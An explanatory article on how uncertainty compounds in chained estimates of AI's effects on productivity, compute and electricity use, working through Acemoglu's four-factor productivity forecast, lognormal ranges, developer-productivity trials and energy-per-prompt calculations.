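# How uncertainty compounds in chained estimates of AI's economic, compute and energy impact

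## What a chained estimate is

A chained estimate is the product of several separately estimated numbers. Most published figures for AI's future effects on productivity, jobs, computing and electricity use are chained estimates. The usual productivity estimate multiplies the share of work that AI could do or speed up by the share of that work for which using AI will be profitable, and then by the saving on each task.

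The arithmetic is simple, but the results vary widely. Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth in labour productivity (output per hour worked) over a decade range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) gives this range, taking both ends from *Miracle or Myth?* by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Productivity in those countries has lately grown by 1 to 1.5% a year. The lowest forecast would raise that growth rate by about a tenth, and the highest would more than triple it. After ten years, output per hour would be about 1.2% higher than it would otherwise have been under the lowest forecast, and about 40% higher under the highest (own arithmetic).

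Most forecasters of AI's effect on productivity do the same kind of calculation, which Bontadini and colleagues call task accounting. Their rough version of the OECD's estimate assumes that AI can help with about 30% of tasks, that firms will profitably automate about 20% of those, that costs on the automated tasks fall by about 30%, and that this takes ten years. Multiplying 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 1/10 gives 0.0018, or 0.18 percentage points a year. In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used the same formula as Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out that they still reached very different results because they put different numbers into it. Acemoglu got about 0.07 points a year, and Aghion and Bunel's median was 0.68.

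### How much of the spread is real

Some of the spread is only a difference in definitions. The 3.5 at the top comes from the consultancy McKinsey. *The economic potential of generative AI*, its report, gives a range that reaches 3.4 points for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) combined with all other automation technologies. The estimate for generative AI alone is 0.1 to 0.6 points a year through 2040.

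The lowest estimate, Acemoglu's 0.07, uses a different measure, total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. When TFP rises, firms also invest more, so output per hour rises by more than TFP does. Economists commonly multiply by about 1.5 to convert TFP to output per hour, which turns 0.07 into roughly 0.11.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts with their assumptions. The table shows some of them and lists McKinsey's two figures separately.

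| Forecaster | Place | What the figure measures | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US | TFP growth added | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | US | productivity and GDP growth added | 0.15 |
| OECD (2024) | US | TFP growth added | 0.25–0.6 |
| European Central Bank paper | euro area | TFP growth added | 0.29 |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | US | TFP growth added | 0.68 |
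| Goldman Sachs | US | labour productivity growth added | 1.5 |
| McKinsey, generative AI only | global | labour productivity growth added | 0.1–0.6 |
| McKinsey, all automation | global | labour productivity growth added | 0.5–3.4 |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation in 20 years | advanced economies | total GDP growth | 18 |
| Epoch AI's GATE model | world | total output growth by 2035 | 30 |

Without McKinsey's larger figure, the highest of the ordinary forecasts is 2.8, from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in 2023. That is still more than twenty times the lowest, so making the definitions consistent does not remove the disagreement.

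Some of the fourteen forecasts share inputs, so they are not fourteen independent pieces of evidence, and they agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements assumed 1.5 points a year partly because Goldman Sachs had already published that number. Acemoglu and the Penn Wharton modellers both took from a single study the assumption that 23% of the work open to AI would be worth automating.

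The last two rows of the table come from models of a whole economy in which automation feeds back into growth, rather than from multiplying a few shares together. Forecasts of this sort have not been converging. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set out paths to 2030 that range from less than half a point of extra GDP growth to growth of 15% a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think anything above 10% is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5% as a baseline. Acemoglu still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55% over a decade when Lichtenberg (2026) profiled him for *Fortune* in June.

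### Why multiply at all

Researchers chain estimates together because nobody can observe AI's total impact, whether for 2035 or for last year. Output per hour rises when firms use better technology, but also when overstaffed firms produce the same output with fewer hours. Annual growth in US labour input was about 1.3 percentage points lower in 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. That combination raises productivity growth whether or not new technology caused it.

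Economists disagree about how much AI shows up in US statistics. Bontadini and colleagues already see its effect, and credit software and software research with half of the 2% average annual growth in US labour productivity between 2017 and 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve judge AI's effect to be small so far and attribute the recent pickup in growth to causes that predate generative AI.

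The parts of a chained estimate are easier to measure than AI's overall impact. Researchers can give an AI tool to some workers and withhold it from others. The economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces results from such studies, including gains of 14% in customer service and 56% in coding. Researchers can also go through lists of what people do in each occupation and mark the tasks that AI could help with. Statistical agencies can ask firms whether they use AI, and in most official counts as of 2024, 5 to 15% did, according to Filippucci and colleagues. None of these figures measures the overall impact, but multiplying them together gives a number that looks like an estimate of it.

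The product then tends to become an input to someone else's estimate. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) surveys published productivity estimates to help set AI's growth effect in a model of the climate and the economy. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes Acemoglu's separate GDP ranges, which together run from 0.93% to 1.56% over ten years, reduces them to their midpoint, and converts that to a single growth rate of 0.12% a year. A later reader cannot recover the range from that rate.

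### A toy chain

The statistical ideas are easier to see on something smaller than an economy. Suppose people send a chatbot 2 billion prompts a day, and each prompt uses 0.5 watt-hours of electricity (a watt-hour is what a one-watt device uses in an hour). Both numbers are invented. Over a year:

2 billion prompts a day × 0.5 watt-hours per prompt × 365 days = 365 billion watt-hours

Each number on the left is a *factor*, written here as a *point estimate*, meaning a single value with no range or probabilities attached. That is fine for 365, but for the 0.5 the analyst should say that the true figure might be several times larger or smaller.

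A *distribution* expresses uncertainty about a number by listing the values it could take, with a probability for each. Say the energy per prompt could be 0.1, 0.5 or 2.5 watt-hours, all equally likely. The *median* is the value that the true figure is equally likely to be above or below, here 0.5. The *mean* is the probability-weighted average, here (0.1 + 0.5 + 2.5) / 3, or about 1.03. They differ because the distribution is lopsided, with the high value much further from the middle than the low one. Somebody paying for the electricity cares about the mean, since it accounts for a small chance of a huge bill, while somebody betting on whether the figure will come in over or under an estimate wants the median.

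The usual measure of spread is the *standard deviation*, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For these three values it is about 1.05. The mean minus one standard deviation is then slightly below zero, but a prompt can't use a negative amount of electricity. Adding and subtracting a fixed amount is therefore the wrong way to describe uncertainty in a quantity known only to within some multiplicative factor.

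Logarithms fix this. The natural logarithm of a number, written ln, is the power to which you raise e (about 2.718) to get that number. The logarithms of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.5 are −2.30, −0.69 and 0.92, which are evenly spaced because each value is five times the one before. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. For the toy chain, ln(2 billion) + ln(0.5) + ln(365) is 21.416 − 0.693 + 5.900, or 26.623, and raising e to that power gives back 365 billion. Work on chained estimates often uses logarithms because they turn the chain into a sum, and statisticians know a great deal about sums of uncertain numbers.

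Three possible values are too few to be realistic. A *lognormal distribution* fills in the gaps: it is any distribution whose logarithm follows the bell curve, so it never goes below zero and it stretches out to the right. To pin one down the analyst can state a *90% interval*, a range judged 90% likely to contain the true value, with 5% left over on each side. Take 0.1 to 2.5 watt-hours as that interval. On a bell curve, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviation of the logarithm, or *log standard deviation*, is

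ln(2.5 / 0.1) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.98

The median is 0.5, halfway between the ends on the log scale. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median times e raised to half the square of the log standard deviation, which gives about 0.81 here. This is lower than the 1.03 of the three-value version because the extremes carry less weight, but it is still 60% above the median. An estimate of "0.5" is therefore incomplete unless the analyst says whether it is the median or the mean.

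The last term is *correlation*, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. It is positive when the two tend to be high together, negative when one tends to be high while the other is low, and zero when they are independent. For estimates, the correlation that matters is the one between the *errors*. Suppose the analyst knows the chatbot's total electricity use for one month and divides it by a count of prompts to get the energy per prompt. If the count wrongly includes automated test messages, the energy per prompt will be too low by the same proportion that the count is too high, and the errors will cancel when the analyst multiplies the two numbers. But if users with more complicated jobs send both more prompts and longer ones, an analyst who underestimates how complicated people's jobs are will underestimate both the number of prompts and the energy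 per prompt.

### Chance, ignorance and the wrong formula

A range can stand for different sorts of doubt, and people mix them up constantly.

Some of the uncertainty comes from chance. People send fewer prompts on Sundays and more before exams, but this hardly matters for a yearly total because the ups and downs average out.

An error in estimating a fixed value does not average out. Last year's average energy per prompt, for example, was a definite number that the company running the servers may know but an outsider does not. If the outsider's estimate is twice the true value, it is wrong by the same factor on all 365 days, so adding more days does not make the total more accurate. Most of the uncertainty in forecasts about AI is of this kind.

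*Structural uncertainty* is doubt about the formula itself. The toy chain leaves out the electricity used to train the model, cool the building and power idle servers at night. If the 0.5 covers only the chips answering the prompt, its range doesn't account for any of these, however carefully the analyst sets it. The chain also treats the number of prompts as unrelated to their cost, though people would probably send more if they got cheaper.

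Much of the disagreement about productivity is of this last type. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a guest commentary on the site AI Frontiers, traces the spread in forecasts of added annual growth, from 0.1% to 30%, to disputes over how AI acts on the economy, such as whether it can automate innovation itself. A survey gives this some support. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and skilled forecasters to predict growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast it would arrive. The numbers in a chain still matter, since Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's differ tenfold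 because of the numbers alone.

### Units

A rise in growth from 1.5% to 2% a year is an increase of half a *percentage point*, or 33%. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth are nearly always in percentage points per year, but some give the total over ten years, and the two are easy to confuse. The AI Frontiers commentary compares Acemoglu's 0.71% over ten years with Korinek's 18% a year and calls the difference 25-fold. On a yearly basis, the difference is about 250-fold (own arithmetic). The two figures still aren't directly comparable, because Acemoglu's is only the growth AI adds, while Korinek's is total growth.

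A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model, and it is so large that people write it in powers of ten. FLOP per second measures speed, so a chip running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day.

The same mistake is easy to make with electricity. A *gigawatt* (GW), a billion watts, is a rate of use, while a *terawatt-hour* (TWh), a trillion watt-hours, is an amount. A steady draw of one gigawatt for a year uses 8.76 TWh. The toy chatbot uses 0.365 TWh a year, equivalent to a steady draw of about 0.04 GW.

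### The order of work

A chained estimate multiplies several factors together. To build or judge one, an analyst first lists every factor with its units and source. The analyst then gives each factor a range and combines the ranges by formula or by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for every factor. The next step is to correct for factors whose errors are correlated, a problem that gets worse in projections of computing power, where growth rates compound for years. The analyst then finds the factor that contributes most to the width of the result, because better data on that factor will help more than better data on the others. The last steps are to ask whether multiplication was the right model and to check the answer against what has happened.

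## Writing out the chain: four numbers behind a productivity forecast

For each number, the list of factors should give what it measures, what it is a share of (its *base*), what period it covers and where it came from. Many problems turn up at this step, before anyone has estimated a range for any of the numbers.

Acemoglu's forecast is a good one to practise on, because it has only four factors and he explains where he got each of them. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies

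0.200 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

and gets a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years (in total, not per year). The first three factors are the usual ones: the share of work open to AI (*exposure*), the share of that for which using AI pays (the *profitable share*) and the saving in labour costs. The 0.535 is labour's share of all costs, which he needs because wages are only part of what it costs to get a task done.

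If the 0.535 held for the whole economy, workers would receive $53.50 of every $100 of US output. Exposed tasks account for 20% of that pay, or $10.70. AI is worth using on 23% of those tasks, which leaves $2.46. Firms save 27% of that, or 66 cents (own arithmetic).

### Why multiplying is allowed

*Hulten's theorem*, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, justifies the multiplication. It applies to small improvements in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output. The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is then the sum of the gains on individual tasks, each weighted by the task's share of GDP. If bookkeeping is 2% of GDP and AI makes it 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%.

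The derivation starts from GDP as the sum, over all tasks, of price times quantity. Suppose AI lets people produce slightly more of some tasks with the same labour and capital. Workers will then move between tasks and prices will shift, but these adjustments add almost nothing. In a competitive economy people and machines are already working where they are worth most, so moving a few of them gains next to nothing. Only the direct effect remains:

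percentage gain in TFP = sum over tasks of (task's share of GDP × percentage gain on that task)

If AI does nothing for most tasks and saves some average amount on the rest, this shortens to

percentage gain in TFP = GDP share of the tasks AI affects × average cost saving on them

Acemoglu's first two factors multiply to give the first term (0.200 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6% of GDP), and the other two give the second (0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, or 14.4%). The average saving should be weighted by GDP so that savings on larger tasks count for more, but Acemoglu uses a plain average of two experiments.

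A 14% saving on 5% of the economy is arguably small enough for the theorem to apply, but the theorem does not apply to a forecast in which AI does half of all work, because the GDP shares would change along the way.

### Exposure: 0.200

The exposure figure goes back to *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what people do in each occupation. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, judged a task exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality. About 15% of tasks qualified with a language model alone, and between 47 and 56% did when software built on top was included. The researchers did not predict when these time savings would happen.

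Acemoglu calculated his 20% separately from these two figures, using a finer set of GPT-4 ratings from the same project that sort tasks by how much of each one AI could do. He set every task rated at 50% or less to zero, grouped what remained by occupation, and weighted the occupations by their share of US wages in 2019–22.

Arnon (2025) applies the same formula to the same ratings in the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, and gets 40%. The difference comes from the tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90%. The project's original definitions sort tasks by whether AI could do none of the work, up to 50%, 50 to 90%, 90 to 99%, or all of it. For convenience, the project also scored these five categories 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Acemoglu read the scores as percentages, so he took the 50-to-90% category to mean that AI could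 do exactly half of each task, and dropped it. He kept only the tasks of which AI could do at least 90%.

Arnon puts the middle category back with a weight of 0.7 and raises the next one's weight from 0.75 to 0.95. The answer does not depend much on those weights, since using the raw scores as weights gives about 38%.

Arnon seems to be right about this, and Acemoglu's own description of the ratings as ranging across 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% fits the explanation. Replacing 0.200 with 0.40 doubles the forecast to 1.3% (own arithmetic), a larger change than any of Acemoglu's own variations produces. That is still a small gain for ten years, so his broad conclusion still holds.

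The age of the ratings is a separate problem. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that they measure what was technically feasible for a language model of early 2023. The raters did allow for software that nobody had yet built, but their guesses date from 2023. Anyone who uses the ratings in a ten-year forecast assumes that the list of exposed tasks will not grow.

### Profitable share: 0.23

The second factor comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), which examines when a firm would save money by building a computer vision system, meaning AI that interprets images, instead of paying people to look at things. For each of 414 visual tasks, the paper compares five years of wages with the cost of building, running and retraining a system good enough to replace the worker on that task. The engineering alone costs $1,765,000 up front and about $243,000 a year afterwards.

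Their example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. Across US non-farm businesses, firms would find it worthwhile to automate tasks that account for 23% of pay for visual work.

Acemoglu applies this 23% to all exposed work, which he admits is "not an innocuous step". He had no equivalent figure for other kinds of AI. The visual tasks account for only 1.6% of pay in US non-farm businesses. Svanberg and colleagues listed these tasks themselves, partly because they read the Eloundou ratings as covering only language tasks. So the 23% is a share of a different and much smaller body of work than the exposed 20% that Acemoglu applies it to.

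Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* defends the comparison by arguing that vision and language models are similar enough to have similar economic effects, because in both cases the technology works but adapting it to each business costs too much. This is reasonable for AI that a firm builds into its own systems, but much less convincing for an office worker who pastes a contract into a chatbot, which requires a monthly subscription and no engineers. When Svanberg and colleagues assume free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the profitable share rises from 23% to 49%, which would raise Acemoglu's total to 1.4% (own arithmetic).

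Some of the same researchers have since produced a lower number. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) let firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. They find that automation is cost-effective for about 11% of the pay for visual tasks when each firm builds its own system, and for far more when one provider sells a system to every firm that does the task. Putting 0.11 into the chain gives 0.32% (own arithmetic). This is probably the weakest of the four factors, because the evidence concerns a different kind of AI from the one in the forecast and the result depends heavily on who pays for the engineering.

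### Labour saving and labour share: 0.27 and 0.535

The 27% is the average of a 40% gain in speed on short writing tasks and a 14% gain in customer service. Acemoglu left out a programming experiment that found a 56% gain because he judged the exercise unusually well suited to the tool. Including it would raise the average to 36% and the final estimate to 0.89%.

He calculated the labour share from US national accounts for 2018–22. It is 0.576 for the economy as a whole and 0.535 once he weights industries by how much exposed work they contain.

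With all four traced, the inventory looks like this:

| Factor | What it measures | Share of what | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | tasks AI could do at least 90% of | US wages | ratings from 2023, no timeline | Eloundou and colleagues, with Acemoglu's cut-off |
| 0.23 | tasks where a vision system costs less than workers | pay for visual tasks | costs at the time of the study | Svanberg and colleagues |
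| 0.27 | time saved with an AI tool | labour cost of the tasks in two experiments | length of the experiments | average taken by Acemoglu |
| 0.535 | labour's share | income in industries with exposed work | 2018–22 | US national accounts |

### Checking the fit

Each share in a chain should be a share of what the previous factor left. The 23% is not, for the reason already given. The 27% has a subtler problem, because Svanberg and colleagues count only tasks where it pays to replace the worker altogether, while in the experiments behind the 27% the workers kept the task and finished it faster. A firm that replaced the worker would save the whole wage, less the cost of the system. Assistants are cheap, so if firms bought those instead, the profitable share should be well above 23%. Both mismatches probably make the estimate too low.

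The periods don't match either, because none of the four factors measures anything over ten years. The 23% is the share that firms would choose to automate "at today's costs", and it becomes a ten-year figure only because Acemoglu assumes that firms will automate that share within ten years. When he instead assumes that costs fall by 10% a year, the profitable share reaches 30% and the TFP gain about 0.9%.

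Finished estimates also need to be compared over the same period. Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimate a gain of about 1% over five years and describe it as larger than Acemoglu's for the US, which is 0.66% over ten years. Their total is about one and a half times as large as his, but their gain per year is about three times as large (own arithmetic).

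A chain can also count the same obstacle twice. Arnon adds an adoption rate to allow for the years that firms take to start using a new tool. He defines it as a share of the tasks that firms can profitably automate, so it does not overlap with the profitability factor. Multiplying Acemoglu's result by the share of firms now using AI would instead count AI's cost twice, because the 23% already excludes some of the firms that don't use it.

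Finally, redoing the arithmetic catches several slips in Acemoglu's article. The 4.6% of GDP appears in one place as 0.046%. A welfare loss of 0.02 × 0.36 appears once as 0.072% and elsewhere, correctly, as 0.72%. The annual gain appears as 0.064%, though 0.66% over ten years is 0.066% a year. None of these affects the main result, but a reader who copied the 0.046% into another chain would be off by a factor of 100.

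### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is too high, because the experiments tested tasks AI is good at. He calls a task *easy to learn* if there is a reliable way to judge the result and a simple link between actions and outcomes. Boiling an egg is easy to learn in this sense, but diagnosing a patient is not, because much depends on context and an AI has to learn largely by imitating people who do the job.

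To split the exposed tasks into easy and hard, he and a research assistant sorted the verbs in the task descriptions by hand ("transcribe" is easy, "hire" is hard), did the same for broader categories of work, and grouped similar tasks by the words they share. They then classified 500 tasks by hand and trained a statistical model to extend those judgements to all 4,089 exposed tasks. The model gives "maintaining equipment service records" a 98% chance of being easy, and interviewing credit card applicants about 10%. It gives writing up climate research 67%, which he concedes is probably too high.

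By pay, 72.6% of exposed work comes out as easy. That divides the 4.6% of GDP into 3.3% easy and 1.3% hard. For the hard part nobody had measured any savings, so he assumed 7%, half of the customer service figure. After multiplying by the labour share, the chain becomes a sum of two products:

0.033 × 0.144 + 0.013 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0053

(The rounded inputs give 0.0052; the unrounded ones give 0.0053.) The TFP gain falls from 0.66% to 0.53%.

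The refinement is sensible, but it has its own double-counting problem. It assumes that hard tasks are as common among the tasks worth automating as among all exposed tasks. In the Svanberg model, systems cost more to build when a task is complex or demands high accuracy, so the 23% probably already excludes many hard tasks. If it excluded all of them, the estimate would go back up to 0.66%.

### From TFP to GDP

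To allow for the extra investment that follows a rise in TFP, Acemoglu uses the standard relation

GDP gain = TFP gain + capital share × growth in capital

with a capital share of 0.43 for US private business. If capital grows in step with output, the growth in capital equals the GDP gain, and solving for that gives

GDP gain = TFP gain / (1 − 0.43) ≈ 1.75 × TFP gain

So a 0.66% gain in TFP becomes a 1.16% gain in GDP, and 0.53% becomes 0.93%. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation, his fuller model gives a GDP gain of 1.4 to 1.56%. He warns against reading these larger figures as a larger benefit, because people consume less to fund the extra investment.

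The 1.75 is a factor like the other four, but it is easy to miss because writers often introduce it when converting one measure to another. It is also larger than the usual 1.5. Two writers could start from the same 0.66% and report 1.0% using 1.5 or 1.16% using 1.75 (own arithmetic).

### Which version?

Acemoglu's 2024 draft gave 0.71%, which people still quote. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post named after the paper, quoted it from the draft's abstract in April, and the AI Frontiers commentary still used it in 2026. The final version, which *Economic Policy* put online in October 2024 and printed as Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, gives 0.66% and 0.53%.

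If the draft used the same exposure, profitable share and labour saving, its 0.71% implies a labour share of about 0.57 (own arithmetic). That is very close to the economy-wide 0.576, so the switch to the lower share for exposed industries probably explains the whole revision. Quoting 0.71% with a labour share of 0.535 mixes the two versions, and readers can catch the error by multiplying the four factors.

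### Is it an upper bound?

Acemoglu calls 0.66% an upper bound, partly because of the hard tasks. Another reason is that fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and much of the exposed work is in small and medium-sized firms, which he expects to be slow to adopt it. He also expects reorganisation to reduce the gains, citing research in which digital technologies took at least 20 years to get past an early flat period.

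The investment point is now dated. Arnon cites a survey in which 26% of US workers were using generative AI at work by late 2024. The reorganisation point is stronger, but it is more about when the gains arrive than how large they are.

The "upper bound" holds only for these inputs. Acemoglu's own variations, which use the programming experiment or assume cheaper computing, exceed it, at about 0.9%. If firms found AI worth using on every exposed task, the same formula would give 2.9% (own arithmetic).

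The more serious objection is that he puts numbers on only two of the four ways AI can raise productivity in his model: taking over tasks, and helping people with the tasks they keep. He leaves out improvements to work that machines already do, because he thinks generative AI affects different tasks. He also leaves out good new tasks and products, saying that they are hard to measure and that the industry is concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data instead.

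Acemoglu also leaves out AI's effect on scientific research, because he judged large advances unlikely within ten years. Critics reply that the missing channels could easily be the biggest ones. Acemoglu partly agrees, writing that the gains from new tasks could in principle exceed the savings on existing ones. Arnon leaves out new products and faster innovation too, and lists both as limitations.

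Research is now the hardest of these omissions to defend. Acemoglu judged in 2024 that it could be left out, before AI systems were doing much research. If AI sped up innovation enough to add only 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, that would match the gain from the whole chain (own arithmetic).

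## Putting a range on each factor

Each factor needs a range. Many factors come from a study that reports a confidence interval, but that interval is nearly always too narrow to use as the factor's range. It covers only *sampling error*, the slight difference in results that would come from testing a different group of people. Researchers can calculate sampling error from their own data, and journals expect them to report it.

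*Transfer error* arises when an analyst applies a result to other workers, other tasks or a later AI model. *Disagreement between studies* is the variation in results when several teams try to measure the same thing. Analysts can't estimate either from a single study's data, so they rarely appear next to the headline figure, though both are usually much larger than the sampling error.

### Time saved per task

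The labour saving is a good factor to start with because researchers have run many experiments on it. Acemoglu averaged two early experiments to get his 27% and left out a third experiment.

The one he left out is *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), in which Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type, took 55.8% less time than those without it. Imas describes the other two studies in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 professionals writing tasks such as press releases and found that using ChatGPT cut the time taken by a randomly chosen subset by about 40%. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer service agents while their firm introduced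 an AI assistant in stages, and found that agents resolved 14 to 15% more issues an hour with it.

Acemoglu averaged a time saving with an output gain. Resolving 14% more issues an hour means spending 12% less time on each, and using time for both results gives an average of 26% instead of 27%. That difference is small, but the two measures diverge quickly as effects grow. Programmers who take 55.8% less time can produce 126% more per hour (own arithmetic).

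*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) later reported a slowdown. In this trial, run for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, 16 developers provided 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. The tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with developers mostly using the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

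The last column of the table converts the main results to one scale (own arithmetic), assuming that people who produce more still work the same hours.

| Work | Design | Reported effect of AI | Time per task with AI (without AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming exercise | controlled trial of Copilot | 55.8% faster | 44 |
| Professional writing | 444 people, random access to ChatGPT | 40% less time | 60 |
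| Consulting tasks that suit AI | 758 consultants with GPT-4 | 25.1% faster | 75 |
| Programming at Google | internal evaluation | 21% less time | 79 |
| Programming at three large firms | three trials, nearly 5,000 developers | 26% more code changes completed | 79 |
| Customer service | staged rollout, 5,172 agents | 14% more issues an hour | 88 |
| Mature open-source projects, early 2025 | 16 developers, 246 tasks | 19% more time | 119 |

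METR's confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. If that is the usual 95% interval, sampling contributes a log standard deviation of

ln(1.39 / 1.02) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.08

The four programming results in the table (44, 79, 79 and 119) have a log standard deviation of 0.41, about five times the 0.08 from METR's interval. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the total is √(0.08² + 0.41²), or about 0.42 (own arithmetic). METR's interval adds almost nothing to that total, so a range based on it alone would leave out most of the uncertainty.

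### Why the experiments disagree

Most of the scatter comes from differences in people and tasks. Becker and colleagues point out that a basic web server is unlike most software development and probably resembles a lot of AI models' training text. Their own developers were an extreme case in the other direction, since they knew their code very well and their projects had high standards.

Results also vary within studies. Imas reports that the less experienced customer service agents gained 30 to 35%, while the best gained almost nothing. The consultants in the table did 19 percentage points worse with AI than without it on a task that GPT-4 was bad at. Each study's average therefore depends on who took part and what they did, and the analyst has to guess how closely the rest of the economy resembles those people and tasks.

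Later models add more transfer error. In February, METR (2026) published a follow-up, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took developers from the original trial 18% less time (interval: 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these numbers unreliable. Between 30 and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who ran several agents at once struggled to report how long each task took.

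METR thinks these problems probably make the speedup look smaller than it is. Its confidence intervals do not account for this bias, and recruiting ten times as many developers in the same way would narrow the intervals without removing it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a 6% speedup overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot, and 25% for the developer who gained most. If the held-back tasks resemble the 12% group, the true average is higher than 6%, but nobody knows by how much.

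The other 2026 evidence points to larger gains but is weaker. METR (2026) surveyed people about their own work in May, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers on value, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial, in which developers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. All of Kwa's models put the resulting gain in researchers' total output above twofold, but some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree, and the calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Epoch AI, a research group, found a small but growing share of days in OpenAI's public Codex repository on which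 a single contributor produced work that AI models estimated would take more than 24 hours unaided.

### A range for the saving

In Acemoglu's chain, the saving applies only to tasks where using AI is profitable. That rules out a large slowdown, because a firm that knew AI was slowing its staff down would stop using it. The low end of the range should still be close to zero, because METR's developers could not tell that they were slower, and firms often have little evidence beyond their workers' impressions.

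For AI as of 2026, I think a median time saving of 31%, with a 90% interval of 8 to 66%, is about right. The six positive results in the table have a median saving of 23%, but nearly all come from models that are now old, so the centre should be somewhat higher. The upper end is close to the 67% saving from a threefold speedup, and the Copilot trial found a 56% saving.

This range is for the average saving across all the work in the chain, so it can be narrower than the range for any one job. It is also based on time alone, so a firm has to subtract the cost of the AI from the saving and adjust for any change in the quality of the work.

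### Energy per prompt

The figure that circulated for years was about 3 watt-hours per ChatGPT query, from a 2023 article by Alex de Vries. Epoch AI replaced it with 0.3 in 2025, and it did so with a small chain of its own. It assumed an answer of 500 tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), two FLOP for each of 100 billion active model parameters per token, and an Nvidia H100 chip that achieves 10% of its peak speed:

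500 × 2 × 100 billion = 10^14 FLOP

10^14 / (989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.1) ≈ 1 second

1 second × 1,500 watts × 0.7 = 1,050 watt-seconds ≈ 0.3 watt-hours

The 1,500 watts is one chip's share of the whole installation's peak power, and 0.7 is the fraction of that peak the installation typically draws. De Vries's figure assumed older chips, a somewhat larger model and, most importantly, 2,000 tokens of output per query, which is several pages of text. So most of the tenfold drop came from a better guess about what people ask chatbots. Epoch considered its own inputs slightly pessimistic, and found that other plausible inputs could give anything from about 0.1 to 4 watt-hours.

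Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) then put the median text prompt to the Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. Counting only the AI chips, in the most efficient data centres, gave 0.10 watt-hours. The larger figure includes the rest of the server, idle reserve machines and cooling. Both figures are correct and have negligible sampling error, but they differ by a factor of 2.4 because they measure different things. The median also goes out of date quickly, having fallen 33-fold in the previous year.

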